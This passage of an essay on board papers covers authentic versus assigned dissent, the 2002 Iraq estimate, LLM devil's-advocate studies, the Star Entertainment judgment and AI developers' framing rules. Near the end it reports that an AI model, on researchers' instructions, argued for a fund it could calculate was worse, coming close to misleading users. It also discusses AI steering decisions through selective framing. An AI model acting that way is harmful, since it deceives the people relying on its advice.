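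*Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent* (Nemeth, Brown and Rogers, 2001) compared authentic dissent with three versions of devil's advocacy, which differed in what the group knew about the advocate's real opinion. Authentic dissent led to more and better solutions than all three, including the one in which the group knew that the advocate agreed with his assigned position. The role itself seems to weaken the argument. Nemeth explained in a Behavioral Scientist interview, *Stop Playing Devil's Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making*, that people can't properly argue with someone who is pretending. So a chair who introduces the finance director's objection with "let's have her play devil's advocate" may weaken it.

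Nemeth counted thoughts and solutions, which doesn't show whether people made better decisions. *Productive Conflict in Group Decision Making* (Schulz-Hardt and colleagues, 2002) tested something closer to a board's work. In this experiment, 201 employees and managers, in groups of three, chose what further information to read before making a decision. Groups whose members really disagreed were less inclined to pick only articles supporting their favourite option than groups with a devil's advocate. Overall, assigned dissent seems better than none, but worse than dissent from someone who actually disagrees.

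### The 2002 estimate on Iraq

In October 2002, American intelligence agencies completed a joint estimate of Iraq's weapons programmes, shortly before Congress voted on whether to authorise war. The State Department's Bureau of Intelligence and Research disagreed with parts of it in writing. Its objections appeared in different places, so the estimate is a useful case for deciding where to put dissent.

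The National Intelligence Estimate's *Key Judgments* (2002) made the bureau's main objection prominent. The first paragraph ends with a pointer to the objection, which appears after the judgments under the bureau's own name. The bureau accepted that Saddam Hussein wanted nuclear weapons and was making at least a limited effort to get them, but wrote that the known activities did not "add up to a compelling case" that he was pursuing a comprehensive programme. Most agencies believed that Iraq was buying aluminium tubes to enrich uranium. The bureau thought the tubes were far more likely to be for artillery rockets, and gave reasons that a reader could check, including the quantities, the way Iraq tested the tubes and its lack of secrecy in buying them.

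Its objection about uranium was much easier to overlook. The estimate stated around page 24 that Iraq was vigorously trying to buy uranium ore, and mentioned reports about three African countries. The bureau's view that the African claims were "highly dubious" appeared on page 84, in the last sentence of an annex headed "Iraq's Attempts to Acquire Aluminum Tubes", and nothing in the released uranium passage directs readers there.

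In January 2003, President Bush told Congress that Iraq had sought uranium from Africa. When reporters asked about this six months later, his national security adviser, Condoleezza Rice, described the bureau's objection as a standard footnote "59 pages away from the bulk" of the estimate. She said that neither she nor the president had known of any doubts about the underlying intelligence (White House, *Press Gaggle with Ari Fleischer and Dr. Condoleeza Rice*, 2003).

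National Journal (2006) reported, citing records and unnamed sources, that Bush received a one-page summary in early October 2002 that included the bureau and the Energy Department's view that the tubes were for conventional weapons. If so, the objection about the tubes, which was near the front, reached him, while the one in the annex apparently didn't. Officials still continued to cite the tubes in public without mentioning the disagreement, so good placement can get an objection read but doesn't ensure that anyone acts on it.

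Members of Congress could read the full text in two secure rooms. Only six senators did, according to a 2005 interview with Senator Jay Rockefeller cited in The American Spectator's *Intelligence Failure*. Everyone else had to rely on briefings or the unclassified paper the CIA published a week before the vote. Carnegie Endowment's *A Tale of Two Intelligence Estimates* (2004) and the Los Angeles Times' *Key Revisions Were Made to CIA Document*, which reports a Senate committee's findings, compare the two versions.

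| Subject | Classified estimate | Published paper |
|---|---|---|
| Aluminium tubes | Named objections from the bureau and the Energy Department | "Some believe" the tubes are for conventional weapons |
| Drones | The Air Force's intelligence director disputes that they are mainly for chemical or biological weapons | No objection |
| Chemical stockpile | "Although we have little specific information", probably 100 to 500 tons | Probably "a few hundred metric tons" |
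| When Saddam would use such weapons | Low confidence | Left out |

The editors also removed "we judge" and "we assess" from several findings, which made opinions read as facts. Officials told the committee that they did this "purely for stylistic reasons", because the paper would represent the whole government. That may be true, and for a board it is more worrying than deliberate distortion, because an editor or LLM asked to make a paper shorter and more direct could make the same cuts without meaning to mislead anyone. Most of the changes made Iraq look more dangerous. Rockefeller said they all did, but Carnegie lists a few alarming passages that were also missing from the published paper.

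The bureau was right about the tubes, but that doesn't show readers should have sided with it in 2002. In the White House's *Senior Administration Official Holds Background Briefing on Weapons of Mass Destruction* (2003), an official pointed out that the bureau was one of six agencies, and that intelligence had badly underestimated Iraq's nuclear programme before 1991. The history was a fair reason for caution, but counting agencies was a poor way to weigh the dispute. The Energy Department had the relevant technical experts, and they doubted that the tubes were for enrichment. But the bureau relied on those experts, so its agreement with them was only partly independent. A reader told only what "most agencies believe" would learn neither of these facts.

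### Where dissent should go and what it should contain

An objection belongs beside the claim it disputes. If the closure paper gives savings of £6.5 million on page 2, the finance director's estimate of £4 million should be on page 2 as well, and in every summary that repeats the savings. Her calculations can go in an appendix. Anyone who uses an LLM to condense the paper should check specifically that the summary includes her objection.

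The dissenter should write the objection, or at least approve the wording, and add her name and role so that directors can judge what she is in a position to know. If two people object, the paper should state whether they reached their views independently. It should also distinguish disagreement about the evidence from disagreement about the conclusion. The Energy Department rejected the tubes as evidence but still agreed that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear programme, whereas the State Department bureau doubted both.

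Each side should also state what evidence would change its mind.

| Who | Position | What would change their mind |
|---|---|---|
| Operations director | Close the plant and save £6.5 million | The largest customer refuses deliveries from the southern plant |
| Finance director | Don't close it yet, because the savings are nearer £4 million | The customer signs a two-year contract for those deliveries |

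Here the board can see that somebody should speak to the customer before the vote. In the released parts of the 2002 estimate, the bureau wrote that it lacked persuasive evidence of a coherent nuclear programme, but neither side named a finding that would have settled the disagreement. If two executives can't name a fact that would change their minds, they may disagree about what the company should value, and the board should treat their dispute as a trade-off.

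Naming dissenters is a problem when they fear for their jobs, but leaving out their names may not protect them, since colleagues in a small team can often guess who holds an unusual view. A better solution is for a director to examine the objection and, if she finds it convincing, present it as her own.

### Whether an AI can dissent

An AI has no job to lose, so it could raise objections that employees keep to themselves. *Enhancing AI-Assisted Group Decision Making through LLM-Powered Devil's Advocate* (Chiang, Lu and colleagues, 2024) tested this idea with groups that received a recommendation from one AI while an LLM argued against either that recommendation or the group's majority. There was some evidence that arguing against the recommendation helped groups judge when to rely on it. A board that receives an AI-written recommendation could ask another AI to argue against it before the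 meeting.

*LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making* (Córdova, Chiang and colleagues, 2026) measured whether groups reached the right answer. The study recruited 414 people online, in groups of three, to choose the best of three job candidates. All three members saw some of the same facts, and each also had facts the other two lacked, so the group could identify the best candidate only by sharing what each member knew. In two-thirds of the groups, GPT-5 followed the chat and stepped in when it seemed useful. It could summarise the discussion, prompt a quiet member, or argue for another candidate when the group agreed too quickly. It did not know the facts about the candidates.

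Without the AI, 15 of 46 groups (32.6%) unanimously chose the best candidate. With it, 26 of 46 did (56.5%), whether it wrote to the whole group or to each member privately. The gain is large, but Córdova and colleagues didn't test the devil's advocate messages separately, so the summaries or prompts may have produced it. The measure also counts a group as wrong if two members chose correctly and the third didn't. Groups with the AI were much more likely to vote unanimously, so some of the gain may come from more agreement, which dissent is unlikely to have caused, rather than from better judgment.

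Power matters more in a company than among strangers online. Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating LLM-Powered Dissenting Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making*, put 96 people in South Korea into groups of three "seniors" and one "junior". The seniors' instructions favoured a safe option, while the junior's favoured a bold one. The junior believed that the seniors would decide on a bonus. Every group held one discussion without AI and another with it. In half the groups, the AI raised its own objections after every eight messages. In the other half, the junior could also send the AI private messages, which it paraphrased and posted as its own. The seniors didn't know about this channel. *Amplifying Minority Voices* (2025) had proposed such a system to protect people with unpopular views.

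| Juniors' average rating, from 1 to 7 | No AI | AI's own objections | AI also relays the junior's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction with the process | 3.79 | 4.92 | 2.92 |
| Psychological safety | 4.25 | 4.08 | 3.17 |
| Feeling marginalised | 3.46 | 2.92 | 4.42 |

The relay was meant to make juniors feel safer, but it made them feel less safe. Some watched the group ignore their argument when it came from the AI. One senior explained, "It's an AI, so I just kind of ignored it." Knowing that a colleague believed the argument might have made the seniors pay attention, but the system hid this. The phrase "some believe" in the published paper on Iraq similarly hid who held the dissenting view. Seniors might respond differently if they knew that some of the AI's messages came from a colleague, but Lee and colleagues didn't test that. In a group of four, it would also be easy to guess which colleague.

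The AI's own objections did better, perhaps because nobody had a personal stake in them. A junior in *Conversational Agents as Catalysts for Critical Thinking* (2025) said that with the AI there, "It wasn't just me who had a different opinion". An almost identical remark appears in the 2026 paper, so the studies probably share participants and shouldn't count as two separate findings. Only 12 juniors experienced each version of the AI. The tasks also had no right answer, so the ratings don't show whether decisions improved. Juniors may have felt better about the discussion, but the groups' final choices still matched the seniors' preference about 80% of the time.

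AI dissent is assigned dissent, because the system produces arguments for whichever side it is given. Nobody seems to have repeated Nemeth's comparison with an AI, but directors have at least as much reason to discount an objection from software as one from a colleague playing a role. An AI also lacks any information it hasn't been given, such as the largest customer's complaint to the finance director last week. The main danger to a board is that a page of fluent objections makes the paper look tested, so nobody asks the colleagues who know the plant and could disagree for their own reasons, like the peers in the Nvidia experiment.

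The preparer can get the benefit earlier by asking an AI for the ten strongest objections to closure and taking them to the finance director, the plant manager and the sales team. If the plant manager agrees with one, it becomes authentic dissent and goes into the paper under her name. Objections that nobody adopts can go in a separate list labelled as AI-generated. The dissent section should name the people the preparer consulted even if none of them objected, because "No dissent" alone could mean that the preparer consulted nobody.

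## Who is responsible for the framing

Suppose the preparer leaves the finance director's objection out of the closure paper, the AI drafts a confident case for closure, and the directors approve it without asking whether anyone disagreed. The largest customer then leaves. In 2026 an Australian judge had to decide how much preparers and directors were each to blame for a similar failure at a casino company, and he also commented on boards' use of AI. For AI developers, the most specific rules on presenting options are the ones they have written themselves.

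### The Star Entertainment case

The Star Entertainment Group, a listed Australian company, dealt with junkets, businesses that bring high-spending gamblers to casinos. The largest junket it dealt with, Suncity, was based in Macau, had a private gaming room at Star and posed a serious money-laundering risk. Star also let customers pay for gambling with China UnionPay cards, although UnionPay prohibited this, and misled its own bank about it. Customers obtained more than A$900 million with these cards between 2013 and 2019, according to *Federal Court finds two Star Entertainment senior executives breached duties* (2026), a statement by the Australian companies regulator, ASIC.

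ASIC sued eleven directors and executives under section 180(1) of the Corporations Act, which requires them to use the care and diligence that a reasonable person would use in the same job at the same company. On 5 March 2026, in *ASIC v Bekier*, Justice Michael Lee of the Federal Court found that the chief executive and the general counsel had breached this duty and that the seven non-executive directors had not. Two other executives had already settled (Lee, 2026, *Australian Securities and Investments Commission v Bekier (Penalty Judgment)*). Lee then imposed penalties on the chief executive and the general counsel (Halstead, Brolsma and colleagues, 2026, *ASIC v Bekier*).

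| Who | What they failed to do | Penalty and ban from managing companies |
|---|---|---|
| Chief executive | Deal properly with a critical report on money-laundering controls and with Suncity's gaming room, and tell the board about the card problem | A$700,000, six years |
| General counsel and company secretary | Inform the board properly about Suncity and the cards (she also took part in misleading the bank) | A$400,000, seven years |
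| Chief casino officer (settled) | Tell the board what he knew about Suncity's gaming room, and recommend ending the relationship | A$180,000, 18 months |
| Chief financial officer (settled) | Stop a misleading email to the bank | A$60,000, nine months |
| Seven non-executive directors | No breach found | None |

Most of these are failures to bring something to the board. The chief casino officer's case is the most striking, because his breach included not making a recommendation. An executive who knows that a relationship is dangerous can't meet his duty by supplying only neutral facts. However, ASIC and the executive agreed on the facts, so nobody contested this point at trial.

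The non-executive directors escaped liability partly because of how management had presented the information. Some of it was in the board packs, but according to Clayton Utz's *What directors and officers need to know about ASIC's Court result*, it was sometimes buried in appendices or understated in the chief executive's reports. The directors could rely on the chief executive and general counsel to raise serious risks unless they had reason to doubt them. According to the official summary of the judgment, reproduced in Dundas Lawyers' *Australian Securities and Investments Commission v Bekier (Liability Judgment)*, a court can't fault a director for not taking steps that a reasonable director would have taken only with information she didn't have.

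ASIC had also set itself the difficult task of arguing both that executives kept critical information from the board and that the board should have noticed, as Corrs Chambers Westgarth's *Information, oversight and modern duty of care* points out. None of the non-executive directors gave evidence, and they didn't have to, since ASIC carried the burden of proof.

This result seems to reward directors for receiving bad papers, because when management hides a risk well, it is harder to prove that the board should have seen it. Lee tried to prevent that reading in the penalty judgment, where he wrote that he had cleared the directors because of the terms of ASIC's case and was not endorsing how the board had worked. With one limited exception, none of them had pursued the obvious risks with the rigour he expected. ASIC did not appeal, so no higher court will decide whether a better-argued case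 would have succeeded.

### Decisions that nobody puts to the board

Australian law protects directors who make a reasonable business decision that turns out badly, but only if they made a decision. Lee could not treat Star's continued dealings with Suncity as one. He reasoned that if the directors had consciously chosen to keep the relationship, the minutes would have recorded the choice and their reasons.

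Carrying on with Suncity was the baseline option, so it needed no paper or vote. The manufacturer's board is in the same position if it keeps the northern plant open for years because nobody proposed anything else. A preparer who includes "keep the plant open" as an option in the board paper, with its costs, gives the directors something to decide and better legal protection.

### Packs too long to read

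Star's directors argued that nobody could reasonably expect them to review hundreds of pages before each meeting, especially when some critical papers arrived only minutes beforehand. Lee answered that, under a principle from a 2011 ruling about the property group Centro, a board can and must control the information it receives, so its directors can't plead that there was too much (Sharry, Hanson and colleagues, 2026, *The role of AI in corporate governance*).

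Yet he agreed with them about the packs. After several hours with such material, he wrote, "no rational person can evaluate all this material meaningfully in the time available". At two minutes a page, a 400-page pack takes over 13 hours to read. Directors read what looks central, skim what might matter, and trust that management would have flagged anything alarming.

The two positions are consistent if the duty is to get the board papers improved rather than struggle through them. A director who can't digest the papers should ask for shorter ones or more time. This works better for a whole board than for one director, because the chair may refuse to postpone the vote and her colleagues may say they have read everything. If a paper arrived ten minutes before the meeting, she can at least ask for that to be recorded in the minutes.

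### What Lee said about AI summaries

According to Mondaq's *Star decision key learnings for the employment and safety context*, Lee saw "considerable potential" in directors' informal use of AI to prepare for meetings, but warned against using AI summaries as a substitute for carefully reading and questioning the board papers. He worried that private reliance on summaries would become normal without an agreed policy, and said any use should be controlled, transparent and covered by a policy the board has formally adopted. He also noted that management and company secretaries may use AI to write the papers. The section 180(1) duty, he said, remains personal and requires "informed human judgment".

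These remarks are what lawyers call *obiter dicta*, which later judges may follow but don't have to. Shadow AI Watch (2026), a website about unapproved AI use, explains that the findings on liability would have been the same without them. The site is obscure, but its reasoning is easy to check, because the conduct that Lee describes in the penalty judgment dates from 2018 to 2020, before generative AI reached the public. Courts outside Australia may find the judgment persuasive, but it doesn't bind them. In *Directors’ duties*, the New Zealand law firm Bell Gully doubts whether courts there will even consider the Australian approach to business decisions relevant.

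The duty itself is binding, however a director reads her papers. Suppose the closure paper mentions on page 240 that the largest customer may leave, and the director's chatbot omits this from her two-page summary. A court would ask whether a reasonable director in her position would have known about the customer. "The summary left it out" would probably be no better an answer than "I skimmed page 240", and it might be worse if she had chosen the tool privately and never checked it. But the duty doesn't require perfection, as Johnson Winter Slattery (2026) notes, and a director who used a summary to find the important pages and then read them would be in a much stronger position.

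### ChatGPT as a legal adviser

*AI in the boardroom: what Australian courts are telling directors* (Neely, 2026) describes another Australian judgment from 2026, *WLLHLL Holdings v Drebber*. Two directors of a private company, who were also shareholders, asked ChatGPT instead of a lawyer how to remove a third director. ChatGPT framed him as an underperforming employee and cited a nonexistent clause of the company's constitution. Justice Black found that the two had treated him oppressively under section 232 of the Corporations Act, and remarked that ChatGPT "did not prove to be a prudent choice of adviser".

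The directors could have caught the invented clause in a minute by checking the company's constitution, but the frame is harder to notice. Describing a man as an underperforming employee suggests warnings and dismissal, while describing him as a co-owner suggests other options, such as negotiating a price for his shares. The directors may have supplied the frame themselves by how they worded the question, as a manager does when asking an LLM how to close a plant. Either way, the court held them responsible for what they did with the answer.

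Neely acknowledges that neither case makes a board liable for using an AI summary. But he wrongly describes *Bekier* as a finding against a casino board, when the only directors or officers found in breach were executives.

### When directors may rely on somebody else's work

No director can check everything in a pack, so company law lets her rely on other people within limits. Section 189 of the Australian Act presumes that relying on information from employees or expert advisers is reasonable if she did so in good faith and assessed the information independently. Anyone suing her can rebut this with evidence. The presumption played no part in *Bekier* because the parties didn't argue it.

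The law firm Holding Redlich thinks information taken directly from an AI is very unlikely to count as professional or expert advice under this rule. It also tells directors to be careful with papers that employees or advisers wrote using AI. So the rule initially protects a director who relies on the operations director's savings estimate, but probably not one who relies on her own chatbot's estimate, even if both figures are £6.5 million and came from the same LLM.

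Delaware, where many large American companies are incorporated, has a similar rule. Section 141(e) of its General Corporation Law protects directors who rely in good faith on the company's records, on reports from its officers, employees and board committees, and on outside experts whom the company chose with reasonable care. The director must reasonably believe that the matter is within the expert's competence. An AI-drafted paper that an officer presents as his own would presumably qualify as the officer's report. A private AI summary is not presented by an officer, and a chatbot would probably not count as a person chosen with reasonable care.

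The protection also depends on the quality of what the directors relied on. In *Smith v. Van Gorkom* (1985), the directors of Trans Union approved the sale of their company at a two-hour meeting, based largely on a 20-minute talk by the chief executive. The Delaware Supreme Court refused to treat the talk as a report they could rely on, because he knew too little about the deal. An executive who presents a fluent AI-written paper without having studied it could leave the board in the same position, though no court seems to have ruled on such a case.

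### Why preparers put everything in

Lee said board packs have grown partly because the people who prepare them fear blame. Unless somebody makes them summarise, they "chuck in everything", and the pack then protects them from blame as well as informing the board. HSF Kramer's *The Star decision* (2026) reports that Lee described management teams as effectively abdicating responsibility through a "data dump".

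The preparer has an incentive to include too much. If the customer leaves and the pack didn't mention the possibility, she will be blamed, but she can defend herself if it was on page 310. Adding pages takes her little time, while ten directors each have to read them. An LLM makes this worse because it can write another appendix in seconds. The directors can cope by having their own LLMs shorten the pack, but the warning about the customer then has to get through two rounds of selection that nobody supervises.

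A long pack may protect senior executives less than it seems. Star's chief executive and general counsel had a duty to raise serious risks, and including some relevant facts at the back of a pack was not enough. Lee's standard requires information to be both comprehensive and digestible, so an executive who knows that the customer may leave should say so where the directors will see it. More junior preparers have no such duty to the board and can only follow what their managers ask for. If managers criticise omissions but never length, the packs will keep growing.

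Shorter board packs carry their own risk, because every cut is a decision about framing. A preparer who reduces 400 pages to 12 has much more control over what the board sees than one who sends all 400. Directors therefore also need to know who chose what to include.

### Disclosing and recording the use of AI

Guidance for boards has begun to deal with this, although much of it concerns meetings and records more than board papers. The Chartered Governance Institute's *Digital Boardroom Governance* (2026), a British guidance note, covers AI summaries, recordings, transcripts, board papers, confidentiality and legal privilege. It also addresses which record counts if a recording, a transcript and the approved minutes differ. The Australian Institute of Company Directors' *AI and board reporting* encourages boards to discuss openly how they use AI and to govern it deliberately instead of tolerating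 "shadow" use. The institute's longer guide offers case studies and a framework for that discussion. The institute has also issued guidance on minutes with the Governance Institute of Australia.

Sharry and colleagues, lawyers at Clayton Utz, are the most direct about disclosure. They say management should be open about whether and how it used AI to prepare board papers, and directors should be equally open about using it to digest them. They also advise companies to test their AI tools for accuracy and check the output against reliable sources. Clayton Utz sells legal advice, and no Australian court has made these recommendations a requirement.

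"AI assisted in preparing this paper" would satisfy a loose reading of that advice but give the board almost no information. For the closure paper, a useful statement might be: "The project team chose the options. An LLM drafted sections 2 to 5 from the attached reports. The finance team checked each figure against its source. Nobody has checked whether the draft leaves out anything important in the reports." Directors need the last sentence most, although it is the one preparers will least want to write. A good statement gives directors a specific question to ask, but it may not change how much they rely on the paper, given how little investors in the fund experiment responded to learning that the adviser's bank had an interest.

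Neely proposes testing whether a stranger reading the minutes could tell the AI's analysis from the directors' own reasoning. The minutes don't have to be a transcript. It is enough to write, "The paper's AI-generated estimate was £6.5 million. The board used £4 million, because the finance director expects the customer to leave."

Records can also be used against people. Sharry and colleagues warn that a court may order a company to hand over AI chats, as it can with emails. If a director's chatbot told her the night before the vote that the customer might leave, and she said nothing at the meeting, the chat is evidence that she knew. Some directors may respond by not asking a chatbot, or by using a personal account that the company can't see. A policy that allows an approved tool and sets out how long the company keeps the chats would at least remove the excuse for using a personal account.

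### What developers ask of their AI

Fining an AI system or banning it from managing companies would achieve nothing. Chief Justice Bell, in *Corporate Responsibility and Directors' Duties in the Era of Artificial Intelligence*, considers whether an AI bot could be liable as a shadow director, meaning someone outside the board whose instructions the directors habitually follow. For now, an AI's developers shape its framing before any preparer or director uses it. OpenAI publishes rules for its models in the *Model Spec*, and Anthropic publishes a constitution for its Claude models. Both companies revise these documents, so the table paraphrases specific versions, the *Model Spec* of December 2025 and the constitution of January 2026.

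| Subject | OpenAI's *Model Spec* | Anthropic's constitution |
|---|---|---|
| Steering | The model must not steer people toward an agenda of its own, including by selective emphasis or omission | Claude must not create false impressions through selective framing, or influence people in ways that bypass their reasoning |
| Balance | By default, it describes the significant views fairly and gives more weight to those with good evidence | By default, it gives balanced information on contested questions in neutral words, without false balance |
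| Disagreement | It briefly points out when a plan seems to conflict with the facts or with the person's wider goals | It gives honest opinions and flags a course of action that seems mistaken |
| The choice | It respects the person's decision once they have understood the concern | It respects people's right to make decisions that are theirs to make |

Neither document covers board papers specifically, so applying them takes some interpretation. An AI that followed either one when asked for an options paper on the northern plant should include leasing if it is a serious possibility, even though the preparer mentioned only closure. It should give the 600 jobs lost as well as the 1,400 kept, show how uncertain the savings are, and tell the preparer if the case for closure depends on a customer who may leave. It shouldn't quietly make the other options sound worse because it thinks closure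 is best.

When somebody asks an AI "Should we close the plant?", the rule to give an honest opinion can conflict with the rule to present the case on each side. Anthropic's constitution partly resolves this conflict by reserving the greatest reticence for questions on which informed people disagree because of their values or because the evidence is unclear. Where the evidence is clear, Claude should say so plainly. An AI advising the manufacturer can therefore say that the smaller new plant is worse than refurbishment on both criteria. The choice between building, refurbishing and outsourcing depends on the directors' values, so a recommendation conditional on those values would satisfy both rules.

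A harder conflict arises because the user is usually the preparer, but the directors make the decision. Both companies let their models write persuasive text on request, and a preparer can legitimately ask for the best case for closure. If she then titles it "Options for the northern plant", the directors will mistake advocacy for analysis. Anthropic's rules also tell Claude not to deceive third parties on a user's behalf, which would cover this if the title appeared in the chat. It usually doesn't, because the preparer may add it after the chat has ended.

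The fund experiment shows another gap, because GPT-5 mini argued for the worse fund on the researchers' instructions and so wasn't pursuing an agenda "of its own". OpenAI has separate written rules against misleading users, but they didn't prevent the model from arguing for a fund it could calculate was worse, which at least came close to breaking them.

Published tests cover only parts of these rules. *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (OpenAI, 2025) used about 500 questions on political and social topics to check, among other things, whether OpenAI's models covered only one side. *Measuring political bias in Claude* (Anthropic, 2025) compared the quality of replies to paired requests from opposing political positions, and Anthropic released the test for others to use. Both companies tested their own models and used AI systems to grade the answers. Conlon and Schwardmann's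 test of 54 models is independent and closer to a test of advice, but it measures only how far the replies favour the user's side. Nobody seems to have published a test of whether an AI writing an options paper includes the serious options, treats them evenly and flags a flaw in the one its user prefers.

A company could adapt Anthropic's method by asking the AI separately for the strongest case for closing the plant and the strongest case for keeping it open, using the same documents. If one case has costs, dates and named customers while the other has only general statements about community and morale, the imbalance comes from either the AI or the documents. Repeating the test with documents that are equally detailed on both sides would show which one is the source.
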